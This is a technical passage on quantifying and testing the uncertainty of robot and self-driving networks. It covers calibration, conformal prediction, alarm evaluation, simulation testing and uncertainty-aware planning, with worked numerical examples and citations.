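A steering network with a variance output predicts a distribution of angles. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018) adapt recalibration to such distributions in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*. Let $F_t(y)$ be the probability that the network assigns to angles up to $y$ for image $t$.

1. For each calibration image, compute $F_t(y_t)$, where $y_t$ is the true angle.
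2. For each level $p$, count the share of images in which $F_t(y_t)$ is at most $p$.
3. Fit a curve $R(p)$ to these shares that never decreases.
4. In use, replace each predicted probability $F(y)$ with $R(F(y))$.

In Kuleshov and colleagues' example, only 80 of 100 true values fall below the model's predicted 95% limit, so the corrected model treats that point as the 80% limit. To get a real 95% limit, the planner finds the predicted level at which the recalibration function $R$ reaches 0.95, which might be 99.5%.

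The correction reduced the calibration error of an approximate Bayesian network on all eight of the small public datasets tested, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. It also reduced the error of Bayesian linear regression on six of the datasets, but increased it slightly on the other two. The method works with any of the estimators in the previous two sections, provided the calibration data are independent and come from the same distribution as the data encountered in use.

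Calibration alone does not make a prediction useful. A network that ignored the camera and always returned the distribution of all steering angles driven in the city would be perfectly calibrated there, but it could not steer a car around a bend. The curve $R$ also applies the same correction to every image, so if the stated spread is too wide in daylight and too narrow at night, the corrected predictions can be calibrated on average and still be wrong in both conditions.

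### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction, and the split version is now the most widely used. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the recipe. For a steering network and an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, it runs as follows:

1. Train the network, and keep $n$ labelled cases out of training.
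2. For each held-out case, compute the size of the error, $s_i = |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$.
3. Sort the errors and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $\hat{q}$.
4. For a new image with prediction $\hat{y}$, report the interval from $\hat{y} - \hat{q}$ to $\hat{y} + \hat{q}$.

With 99 held-out errors and a miss rate of 10%, $k$ is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the bound is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 3 degrees, the car reports every steering angle with a margin of plus or minus 3 degrees.

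The proof needs only ranks. Add the error on the new image to the 99 held-out errors, and suppose that all orderings of the 100 numbers are equally likely and that there are no ties. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 90%. In that case at most 89 held-out errors lie below it, and it cannot exceed the 90th smallest of them. In general,

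$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the interval contains } y) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

where the upper limit again assumes no ties. The argument uses no facts about the network. It holds for a badly trained network, whose errors simply lead to a wide interval, and for one that outputs a single angle with no uncertainty estimate. This weakens the claim that a robot can use a black-box network only if it has a measure of uncertainty for each prediction, because a team can bound the network's errors without one.

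An uncertainty estimate makes the interval more informative. If $u(x)$ is the standard deviation from an ensemble or from dropout, engineers can use $|y - \hat{y}|/u(x)$ as the score in step 2, and the interval becomes $\hat{y} \pm \hat{q}\,u(x)$. With $\hat{q} = 2$, a daylight image with a standard deviation of 1 degree gets an interval of ±2 degrees, and a dusk image with a standard deviation of 3 degrees gets ±6 degrees. The average coverage is guaranteed even if $u(x)$ is random noise, but the widths are then useless. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call the score the most important choice in the method. One of their exercises applies to the fork in the road, where a single normal distribution points the car at the divider. If two models each predict one branch and the score is the smaller of their errors, the method can produce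 two short intervals with a gap between them.

For classifiers, a common score is one minus the softmax value of the true class. If $\hat{q}$ is 0.8, the robot keeps every class with a softmax value of at least 0.2. If the values are 0.67 for car, 0.24 for truck and 0.09 for bicycle, the set is {car, truck}. No set would include a horse on the road, because the network has no class for it.

### How many cases a rare failure needs

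A miss rate of 10% is far too high for many safety decisions. For a rate of 0.1%, $k$ is $\lceil 0.999(n+1) \rceil$. With 998 held-out cases, $k$ is 999, but there are only 998 errors to rank, so the method can only return an infinite interval. A finite bound needs at least 999 cases. With exactly 999, the bound is the largest error in the set, so one mislabelled image could determine the safety margin of the whole fleet.

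The conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the team might have collected, so the true coverage with the team's one set can be lower. Angelopoulos and Bates show that this coverage varies between sets according to a beta distribution with parameters $n+1-l$ and $l$, where $l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$. For 99 cases and a target miss rate of 10%, the coverage has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 points. For 999 cases and a target of 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above 0.1%, and a 13.5% chance that it is more than double that. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 independent cases and must use the largest error among them as the bound. Showing by direct testing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes the same number of cases, so conformal prediction does not reduce the amount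 of evidence that rare failures require.

### Good average coverage, bad nights

The guarantee also averages over all the situations in which the robot operates. Suppose that 95% of the frames come from daytime and the interval contains the true value in 94% of them. The other 5% come from night, where the interval contains it in only 14%. The overall coverage is

$$0.95 \times 0.94 + 0.05 \times 0.14 = 0.893 + 0.007 = 0.90$$

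The system meets its 90% target exactly, yet at night the true value is outside the interval in six frames out of seven.

Calibrating each group separately, with one sorted list of errors for daytime and another for night, makes the guarantee hold within each group. This requires more data, since guaranteeing a miss rate of 0.1% at night takes at least 999 night cases. If night makes up 5% of the recordings, the team has to collect about 20,000 cases in total or record more at night. Engineers can also calibrate by true class, so that the prediction sets contain the correct label as reliably for pedestrians as for cars.

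Group-wise calibration works only for groups that the engineers thought of and that the robot can recognise in use. A clock or a light sensor can identify night, but a delivery robot has no sensor that detects pavement unlike any in the calibration set. Engineers also cannot keep dividing the data until every situation has its own group because, as Angelopoulos and Bates note, no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without further assumptions.

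### Exchangeability, and why driving breaks it

The rank proof assumes that the held-out cases and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though the cards are not independent.

The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction assumes that calibration and test data are exchangeable, but frames from a moving robot are not. If the network is off by 5 degrees in one frame, it will probably be off by about as much a tenth of a second later. The light fades over the evening, so late frames differ systematically from early ones. The robot's own actions also affect the data, because a wrong turn leads to images that a correct turn would have avoided. Shuffling the frames of a single drive before splitting them can hide the problem, because near-copies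 of each test frame end up in the calibration set. Coverage then looks excellent on that drive but not on the next one.

Treating a whole route as one case can restore exchangeability. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) does this for software agents that follow written directions through scanned buildings. It reduces each calibration route to its worst step score and applies the rank argument to routes. With probability $1-\alpha$, the correct action then lies in the predicted set at every step of a new route. This is much stronger than a guarantee for each step, because if each of 20 steps has 95% coverage and the misses are independent, all 20 are covered only 36% of the time.

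When Feliren and colleagues split routes from the same pool at random, the average whole-route coverage stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the target. When they calibrated in one set of buildings and tested in another, coverage fell below the target because the change of buildings also broke exchangeability between routes. The method also needs a lot of data, since a whole-route miss rate of 0.1% would require at least 999 recorded routes, however many frames each contains.

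### Reweighting the calibration data

If engineers know how conditions will change, they can weight the held-out errors to match. Suppose a delivery company calibrates on 1,000 independent cases, 5% of them at night, and then starts making half its deliveries at night. Each night error gets a weight of $0.5/0.05 = 10$, and each daytime error gets $0.5/0.95 \approx 0.53$. The bound is the weighted 90th percentile of these errors, with a small allowance for the new case. The average guarantee holds again if the weights are right and the same image still has the same correct answer.

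Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, usually calculated as $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, from 1,000 cases to about 190. (Angelopoulos and Bates print the numerator without the square, apparently by mistake.) Weighting also doesn't help in the mountain village if the calibration set contains no villages, because there are no village errors to give more weight to.

For gradual changes of an unknown kind, engineers can give recent errors more weight than old ones. Let $\epsilon_i$ measure how far the distribution behind case $i$ lies from the current one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $\tilde{w}_i$ be its normalised weight. Coverage is then at least

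$$1 - \alpha - 2\sum_i \tilde{w}_i\,\epsilon_i$$

If every past case differs from the present by 0.05, a 90% target guarantees only about 80%. Because $\epsilon_i$ is always unknown in practice, the formula shows why recent data should get more weight but does not give a number a safety engineer could sign off on.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop exchangeability altogether. Their method adjusts the miss rate used to build the interval after each prediction:

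$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target, $\alpha_t$ is the working value at time $t$, $\gamma$ is a step size, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and the paper's step size of 0.005, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. Each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

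Let $m_T$ be the share of the first $T$ intervals that missed, and let $b$ be the larger of $\alpha_1$ and $1-\alpha_1$, where $\alpha_1$ is the starting value. Whatever the data, even if an adversary chose them,

$$|m_T - \alpha| \le \frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{b}{\gamma}\right)$$

The proof starts by bounding $\alpha_t$. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite and must contain the true value, so $\alpha_t$ rises at the next step. If it goes above one, the interval is empty and must miss the true value, so $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, which bounds the total of all its adjustments. That total is $\gamma$ times the sum of $(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$, so the average of $\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t$ approaches zero as $T$ grows.

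With a starting value of 0.1, the right-hand side is $181/T$. For a car that makes 10 predictions a second, the bound allows a miss rate anywhere from 0 to 40% in the first minute, and from about 9% to 11% over half an hour. The bound does not limit when the misses occur. If $\alpha_t$ were 0.1 when the car entered the village, the car could miss 23 times in a row before the interval became infinite, travelling 69 m at 30 m/s. If easy motorway driving had first let $\alpha_t$ rise to 0.3, it could miss 67 times in a row, over about 200 m.

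The long-run miss rate can also be correct while the intervals are useless. If every finite interval misses in the village, the method settles into a cycle of about nine infinite intervals followed by one miss, for a 10% miss rate. An infinite interval is a clear reason to stop but doesn't help with steering. Gibbs and Candès report a related criticism by Bastani and colleagues that the method may reach its target only by correcting past mistakes, alternating between intervals that are too wide and too narrow.

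The update also requires the true value soon after each prediction. A car can measure the position of the vehicle ahead a moment after predicting it, but may never find out that its network missed a pedestrian, so $\mathrm{err}_t$ is unknown in the cases that matter most. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) has to compare one learned safety score with a later one, because the robot never observes its true state. The paper describes the result as a soft safety guarantee.

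Later work mainly tries to make the method react faster. A large $\gamma$ makes it respond quickly but also makes the intervals fluctuate, and the best value depends on how fast conditions change, which is unknown in advance. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, run several copies with different step sizes and favour those that have done best recently. They tested this on stock-market volatility and COVID-19 case counts, where several misses in a row do less harm than they would in steering a vehicle. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises the past errors from which the method builds its intervals. It leaves the update rule for $\alpha_t$ unchanged, so the long-run guarantee still holds. For robot control, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026),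 in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, combine the update with learned upper and lower limits, so the interval can be wider on one side and change with the robot's state. This can avoid needlessly wide margins in easy conditions, but the update still widens the interval only after a miss.

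## Testing the estimates before deployment

After calibrating its estimates, a team still has to check that they suit the robot's planned response, and no single score is enough for this. Suppose a detector classifies the lane ahead as clear or blocked and is right on 95% of frames. If it reports 95% confidence on every frame, it is perfectly calibrated, but the robot can't use that confidence to decide when to stop because it never changes.

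### Four measures and how they mislead

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how closely stated confidence matches observed accuracy. Engineers sort the $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and average the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}(B_m) - \mathrm{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

The average gaps between confidence and accuracy that Guo and colleagues reported are ECEs.

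For a classifier, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. It is a *proper scoring rule*, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities.

To test an alarm based on uncertainty, engineers plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of errors caught against the share of correct answers that trigger a false alarm as the threshold varies. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen error has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct answer.

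A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as the robot refuses more cases, starting with the least certain. It plots the error rate among the remaining cases (the risk) against the share of cases that remain (the coverage). "Coverage" means something different here than it does for an interval.

The table compares the constant detector with a second one that is also right on 95% of frames. The second detector is 99% confident on nine frames out of ten and 59% confident on the rest, and its accuracy matches its confidence in both groups.

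| Question | Measure | Constant confidence | Varying confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does confidence match accuracy? | ECE | 0 | 0 |
| How well did the probabilities predict the outcomes? | NLL | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Are errors more uncertain than correct answers? | AUC | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| How many errors remain after refusing 10% of frames? | Risk at 90% coverage | 5% | 1% |

The ECE does not distinguish between the two detectors. It can also be low when confidence is far too high in a dangerous minority of cases. If 1% of frames are foggy and confidence exceeds accuracy by 60 percentage points in those frames, they add only 0.6 points to the ECE.

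The NLL does separate the detectors, but it can put too much emphasis on very small probabilities, as Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. A single frame in which the network gave the correct answer a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to the total, as much as about 70 average frames from the constant detector. The NLL also measures accuracy and uncertainty together, so a network can score better just by making fewer errors.

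The AUC depends only on the ranking, so it stays the same if every uncertainty is ten times too small.

Researchers often reduce a risk-coverage curve to the area under it, which averages over settings that no robot would use, such as refusing half of all frames. The result can also look too good if the uncertainty score contains information about the outcome. *GroundControl* (Darabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) scored 300 navigation episodes and ranked the failures almost perfectly for one of its agents. However, the score includes how much closer to the target the agent had got by the end of the episode, and the paper defines success as coming within 1 m of the target. The ranking is therefore little evidence of how early a robot could have detected the failure.

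### Why most alarms can be false

Take 10,000 runs, of which 1% fail. A monitor that catches 95% of failures, with false alarms on 5% of good runs, flags 95 of the 100 failures and 495 of the 9,900 good runs. The share of its alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 495} \approx 16\%$$

This monitor would have an excellent AUC, about 0.99 if the scores of good and failed runs are normally distributed with equal spread. But the AUC does not depend on how rare failures are. If only 0.1% of runs failed, fewer than 2% of the alarms would come from failed runs.

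If 1% of runs fail, the team would have to cut false alarms to about 1% of good runs for half of the alarms to be real. Whether this is necessary depends on the consequences of a needless response.

### Tests under distribution shift

Much later work builds on a comparison by Ovadia and colleagues. They trained classifiers on images, newsgroup posts and ad-click records, then made the test data progressively less like the training data. For the larger image collections, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. They compared methods including temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational Bayesian networks and ensembles of ten networks.

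Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift increased, and good calibration on familiar data did not usually carry over to shifted data. On the advertising data, temperature scaling gave worse probabilities under shift than no correction. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. Doubling the width of a single network did not have the same effect, so the gain did not come just from extra capacity. The variational network did best on handwritten digits but was hard to train on larger problems, so a team that chose its method on a toy dataset could easily have picked the wrong one.

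Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) extended this kind of test to continuous outputs in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. They compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, with a target coverage of 95%. The test conditions overlapped with the training conditions under "soft" shift but mostly did not under "hard" shift, which included, for example, ship speeds above any in the training data. The table shows the average coverage for five of the methods, and the interval width as a share of the full range of true values.

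| Method | Familiar data | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 31% |
| Variational Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 29% |
| Split conformal prediction | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 22% |
| Gaussian process with conformal correction | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% |

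The five methods perform similarly on data like the training data. All of them fail under a large distribution shift, and the method with the highest coverage achieves it with intervals that span two thirds of the output range. Ensembles no longer have a clear lead, although seven datasets may be too few to reveal a real difference between methods.

The ensemble failed under hard shift because its intervals were too narrow overall. They were still wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, so estimates like these might be good enough to trigger an alarm.

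Lawal and colleagues also tuned each method on familiar data, as a team has to do before deployment. The resulting improvements had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements under hard shift, so tests on familiar data cannot show which estimator will work best under such a shift. In one air-quality sensor dataset, a Gaussian process had coverage of at least 93% on held-out hours before December, then 69–74% every month until March. None of the datasets involved camera images, so the exact figures may not hold for robots.

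Large pretrained networks still have this problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested such networks on satellite images with simulated cloud. Under heavy cloud, temperature scaling left one network's ECE at about 0.40, and ensembles helped only partly. A Gaussian process on top of the network's features roughly halved the overconfidence.

### Why recordings are not enough

The tests above are *open-loop*, meaning that a network processes recorded data and engineers compare its outputs with the correct ones. In a *closed-loop* test, the network controls the robot, usually in simulation, so its actions affect what the sensors measure next.

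Suppose two steering networks each point the car 1 degree off course in every frame. One alternates between left and right, so its car stays near the middle of the lane. The other always errs to the left, and after 50 m its car is almost 0.9 m out of position. On recorded data, their average absolute errors are identical, because every image shows the road from the human driver's position. In a closed-loop test, the second network soon receives images from the edge of the lane, which may be unlike its training data and lead to larger errors.

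A recording of one driver may contain few of the situations that another controller would encounter, so testing on it cannot show whether the uncertainty estimate would rise in those situations.

Averages over recordings also mostly reflect uneventful driving. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) adds that equal errors can have very different consequences. For example, moving into the left lane may be safe while moving into the right lane hits another car. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop scores often penalise valid alternatives to what the human driver did, and that the recorded traffic does not react to the system's actions.

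*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) showed that two networks with identical prediction error can drive very differently. Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison with 82 variants of a driving network. Two open-loop measures designed to predict driving success correlated only weakly to moderately with the closed-loop score, at 0.22 and 0.56. Weighting each error by the network's uncertainty raised the correlation to 0.69 when dropout estimated the uncertainty and 0.80 when an ensemble did. Uncertainty estimates may therefore help engineers choose between networks before deployment. But on long outdoor routes with a small radio-controlled car, the unweighted error predicted the driving score better than the weighted error did.

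Newer open-loop tests check a planned path for collisions and progress instead of measuring its distance from the human's path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published scores from one such test, NAVSIM, with closed-loop results. The rank correlation was 0.90 across eight planners, whereas distance from the human's path had no significant correlation with closed-loop results in a set of seven. The collision part of the NAVSIM score had a correlation of only 0.45, probably in part because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. NAVSIM scores are therefore less useful to a team that cares mainly about collisions than the 0.90 correlation suggests.

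Closed-loop scores can also be misleading. Under one common set of rules for the CARLA driving simulator, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.50, and each penalty for slow driving multiplies it by 0.70. Two slow-driving penalties multiply it by 0.49, which lowers the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. A car that slows down when it is uncertain, as its designers intended, could therefore lose points for doing so. Engineers should count collisions and needless stops separately.

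### Uncertainty compared with simulated crashes

Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, compared uncertainty with crashes in the Udacity driving simulator. They trained two networks to steer from camera images. One output an angle, and the other selected one of 200 narrow ranges of angles. Both used Monte Carlo dropout with 128 passes.

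In the first test, a person labelled 200 predicted angles as safe or unsafe. The first network's variance identified the unsafe angles with an AUC of 0.64, and the second network's mutual information (the disagreement between passes) identified them with an AUC of 0.77. The two measures came from different networks, so the comparison does not show that mutual information is the better measure.

In the second test, the networks drove until they crashed. In the five crashes for which the paper gives timings, mutual information peaked between 1.2 and 5.2 seconds before the crash. With a threshold chosen to warn three seconds ahead, the monitor caught 73% of crashes but also raised false alarms at 28% of normal moments. If a crash followed 1% of moments, fewer than 3% of alarms would precede a crash. Mutual information therefore helped predict crashes, but the monitor raised too many false alarms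 to be used to stop a car.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) reports a larger comparison in the same simulator, covering 265 failures caused by bad weather, darkness or deliberately introduced faults in the network. The table gives averages for warnings one to three seconds before a failure. The autoencoder is a separate network that raises an alarm when it cannot reproduce the camera image well, so it needs no uncertainty estimate from the steering network.

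| Monitor | Failures caught | Alarms that were real | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 92% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 94% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 94% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| Autoencoder | 79% | 60% | 12.8 ms |

The ensemble of five did better than the autoencoder overall, but in the most severe conditions 72% of the autoencoder's alarms were real, compared with 42% of the ensemble's. Grewal and colleagues report each monitor at the threshold setting that worked best in the test, so the figures are probably optimistic. They also depend on how common failures were. If failures were ten times rarer relative to normal driving, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, the share of the ensemble's alarms that were real would fall from 78% to about 26%.

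Predicting a crash is useful only if the car can then avoid it. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) tested whether a simulated car could avoid a stationary obstacle 40 m away. For each image, they sampled many plausible versions of the car's network. If fewer than 70% of the sampled steering angles were close to the chosen one, the car slowed down and alerted the operator. Below 60%, it braked and asked the operator to take over.

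In unfamiliar conditions, this raised the share of safe runs from 0% to 90% (±5 points). In familiar conditions, every run was safe and the car never requested help. These results are more direct evidence for the safety value of uncertainty estimates than the tracking errors in Loquercio and colleagues' drone simulation. But the team chose the thresholds after studying how uncertainty changed as the car approached the obstacle, and did not compare the method with an ordinary radar-triggered brake.

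In a separate roundabout test without the stopping rule, the results depended heavily on the conditions chosen. The dropout network was the only one to drive perfectly in its training conditions. It was safe in 87% of runs across several kinds of weather, but in 58% when rain was included.

*Fail2Drive* (2026) introduces such changes in a more controlled way. It pairs each ordinary route in CARLA with a second one at the same location that differs in only one feature. *BLUE* (2026) describes the benchmark's 100 pairs, whose changes include an animal crossing and a completely blocked road. According to *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), the success rate of leading driving networks falls by an average of 22.8% on the changed routes. *Fail2Drive* measures driving success, not uncertainty, but a team could use the pairs to check whether its uncertainty estimate rises when the change makes the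 network fail and stays low when the change is harmless.

### How many runs are enough

If a robot fails with probability $p$ in each independent run, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 runs, this is

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

A team needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. A common shortcut for estimating this upper limit when no run fails is to divide 3 by the number of runs. If one run fails, the team needs about 4,740 runs in total to support the same claim. If it retrains the network after the failure, the earlier runs tested a different network, so strictly the count starts again.

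Michelmore and colleagues use a more general formula from their 2019 paper, which gives the number of runs needed to estimate any probability to within $\theta$ with confidence $1-\gamma$:

$$n > \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}$$

The formula requires 738 runs for a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence and about 1.8 million for a margin of 0.1 points. It requires many more runs than the calculation above because it works for any failure rate, while that calculation assumes that every run succeeds.

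Testing the monitor takes even more runs, because its detection rate can be measured only on runs that fail. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of failures, a team must test it on 59 independent failures, and it must catch every one. At a failure rate of 0.1%, collecting that many failures takes about 59,000 runs. Researchers therefore provoke failures in simulators, but a monitor that catches those may miss failures that arise on their own.

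Simulation makes large numbers of test runs practical but introduces errors. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), repetition reduces sampling uncertainty but not systematic errors in the simulation. For example, if the simulator renders wet roads incorrectly, more runs will not correct the result.

### A test procedure

1. Write down the robot's response, the failures it has to prevent, and the acceptable rates of missed failures and false alarms.
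2. Divide the data by drive, site or vehicle, not by frame. Keep one part for setting thresholds and another for the final test.
3. On familiar data, measure accuracy, NLL and calibration, or coverage together with interval width. Do this for each important condition as well as overall, and include a constant estimate for comparison.
4. Repeat the measurements under increasing shift, including conditions that the training data do not cover at all.
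5. Fix the alarm threshold and calculate what share of alarms will be real at the failure rate expected in service.
6. Run closed-loop simulations with the response turned on and off, and with a simpler safeguard in its place. Count collisions and needless stops, and measure how long before each failure the alarm comes.
7. Repeat a sample of the runs on the physical robot and compare the results with the simulation.
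8. Report the failure rate with a confidence limit based on the number of independent runs.

Several results at these steps indicate a bad estimate:

- The uncertainty hardly changes between frames, or stays flat while errors grow under shift.
- Coverage is on target overall but far below it at night or in rain.
- The intervals contain the true value only because they are too wide for the planner to use.
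- The alarm usually comes when the robot no longer has time to respond.
- Each new location needs a new threshold.
- The robot does no better with the estimate than with a fixed speed limit or another simple safeguard.

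## Using uncertainty in planning and control

The most direct way for an uncertainty estimate to change a robot's behaviour is to set how far the robot stays from obstacles. Suppose a warehouse robot drives along a wall, and its network estimates the distance to the wall with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.1 m. The engineers accept a 0.1% risk of contact. This is a **chance constraint**, a requirement that a safety condition hold with at least a stated probability:

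$$P(d > 0) \ge 1-\alpha, \qquad \alpha = 0.001$$

Here $d$ is the true distance. A normally distributed error exceeds 3.09 standard deviations in one direction with probability 0.1%, so the planner meets the constraint by keeping the estimated distance above a fixed margin of $3.09 \times 0.1 \approx 0.31$ m.

If the true standard deviation is 0.2 m, the same margin covers only 1.55 standard deviations, and the error exceeds it about 6% of the time, 60 times the accepted rate. The shape of the distribution matters even more. If the engineers knew only that the error had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 m, they would need a margin of about 3.2 m to stay within the accepted rate for every possible distribution.

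The 0.1% risk also applies only to a single moment. The risk over 20 moments is at most the sum of the individual risks, so allowing 0.005% at each moment keeps the total within 0.1%. If errors are normally distributed, this raises the margin only to 0.39 m, but checking that real errors exceed that margin so rarely would take tens of thousands of independent measurements.

### Planning over an ensemble of learned models

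A moving robot also has to predict where its actions will take it. In **model predictive control** (MPC), a computer searches for the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, such as the next two seconds. The robot executes only the first action and takes new measurements before the computer plans again.

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, combined MPC with an ensemble. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) describes the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

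1. Train several networks on the robot's past movements. Each one predicts a distribution over the next state from the current state and action.
2. Propose many action sequences.
3. For each sequence, simulate a set of *particles*, which are imaginary copies of the robot. Each particle draws its next state from a network's prediction, step after step, up to the horizon.
4. Score each sequence by the average reward of its particles.
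5. Search for better sequences near the best ones, then execute the first action of the winner.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on this method, randomly assigns each particle to one network and keeps it there for the whole planning round. The fixed assignment matters because a learned model tends to repeat its errors. Suppose half the networks predict a drift of 0.1 m to the left at every step and half predict the same drift to the right. After 25 steps, particles that keep their network are 2.5 m to the left or right. If they switched networks at random at each step, most of the drift would cancel and the standard deviation of their positions would be 0.5 m.

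On a simulated two-legged runner, Chua and colleagues needed 8 and 125 times fewer samples than two leading methods that learn without a dynamics model. On several tasks, their method matched the final performance of such methods, but it gives no safety guarantee. If 19 of an action sequence's 20 particles earn 10 points and one crashes and loses 50, the average is 7, so the planner prefers that sequence to a safe one that always earns 6. Engineers could reject any sequence in which too many particles crash, but checking a 0.1% limit this way takes thousands of particles per sequence. Even then, the check would miss an error that all the networks share.

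### Exploring without leaving the safe region

A robot that learns by trying actions may damage itself before its model is accurate. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) limits the robot to actions that can already be shown to be safe using its model. The model is a Gaussian process, which gives a mean and a standard deviation for the result of each action. The method also needs a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns each state a number that behaves like energy. If this number falls at every step, the robot settles into its target state.

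1. Engineers supply a controller that is safe in a small region around the target state.
2. For each state on a fine grid, the computer takes the highest plausible energy after the next step and checks that it is lower than the current energy.
3. The safe region extends up to the highest energy level below which every grid state passes.
4. The robot tries an action inside this region whose result is uncertain but which cannot take it outside.
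5. The computer updates the model, then looks for the controller that gives the largest safe region.

For example, a state has an energy of 1.0, and the model predicts 0.8 after the next step, with a margin of 0.3. The energy could rise to 1.1, so the state fails. Once nearby measurements have cut the margin to 0.1, the highest plausible energy is 0.9 and the state passes. An earlier paper, *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), used experiments to learn the safe region of a fixed controller, with a high probability that the system would never leave that region.

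The guarantee holds only if the model's margins hold, and those usually depend on a known limit to how rough the unknown function can be. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* that such a limit is very hard to obtain in practice and that these methods usually struggle with sudden jumps. Such a jump occurs when a wheel reaches ice or a foot touches the ground. The grid is another restriction, because 100 values for each of four state variables already make 100 million points.

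Tokmak and colleagues replace the roughness limit with a method for drawing random functions that could plausibly be the unknown one. They adjust each function to fit the measurements so far, and the highest and lowest values at each point form the edges of an uncertainty tube. In an example with 1,000 control settings, standard theory required 21,338 random functions for a tube that contains the unknown function with 90% probability. Only a few functions touch the tube's edges, and a method that accounts for this needed 674, after drawing 1,877 in total.

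They then tuned two settings of a controller that balances a real pendulum on a rotating arm. The arm had to stay within 90 degrees of its starting direction and the pendulum within 45 degrees of upright. Neither limit was exceeded in 20 trials, and the final controller wobbled much less than the first. They did not test a competing method on the hardware. Even if the trials are treated as independent, 20 trials without a violation show only that the violation rate is below about 14%, and the method's settings allowed a rate of up to 10% per trial. The guarantee fails if the true function is unlike the random functions, for example because the engineers assumed the response was smoother than it is.

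### Model predictive control with conformal margins

Conformal prediction sets a margin from past errors without assuming a normal distribution. To turn that margin into a limit on the robot's actions, Zhou and colleagues use a **control barrier function** $h(x)$, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Without noise, the controller may choose only actions for which

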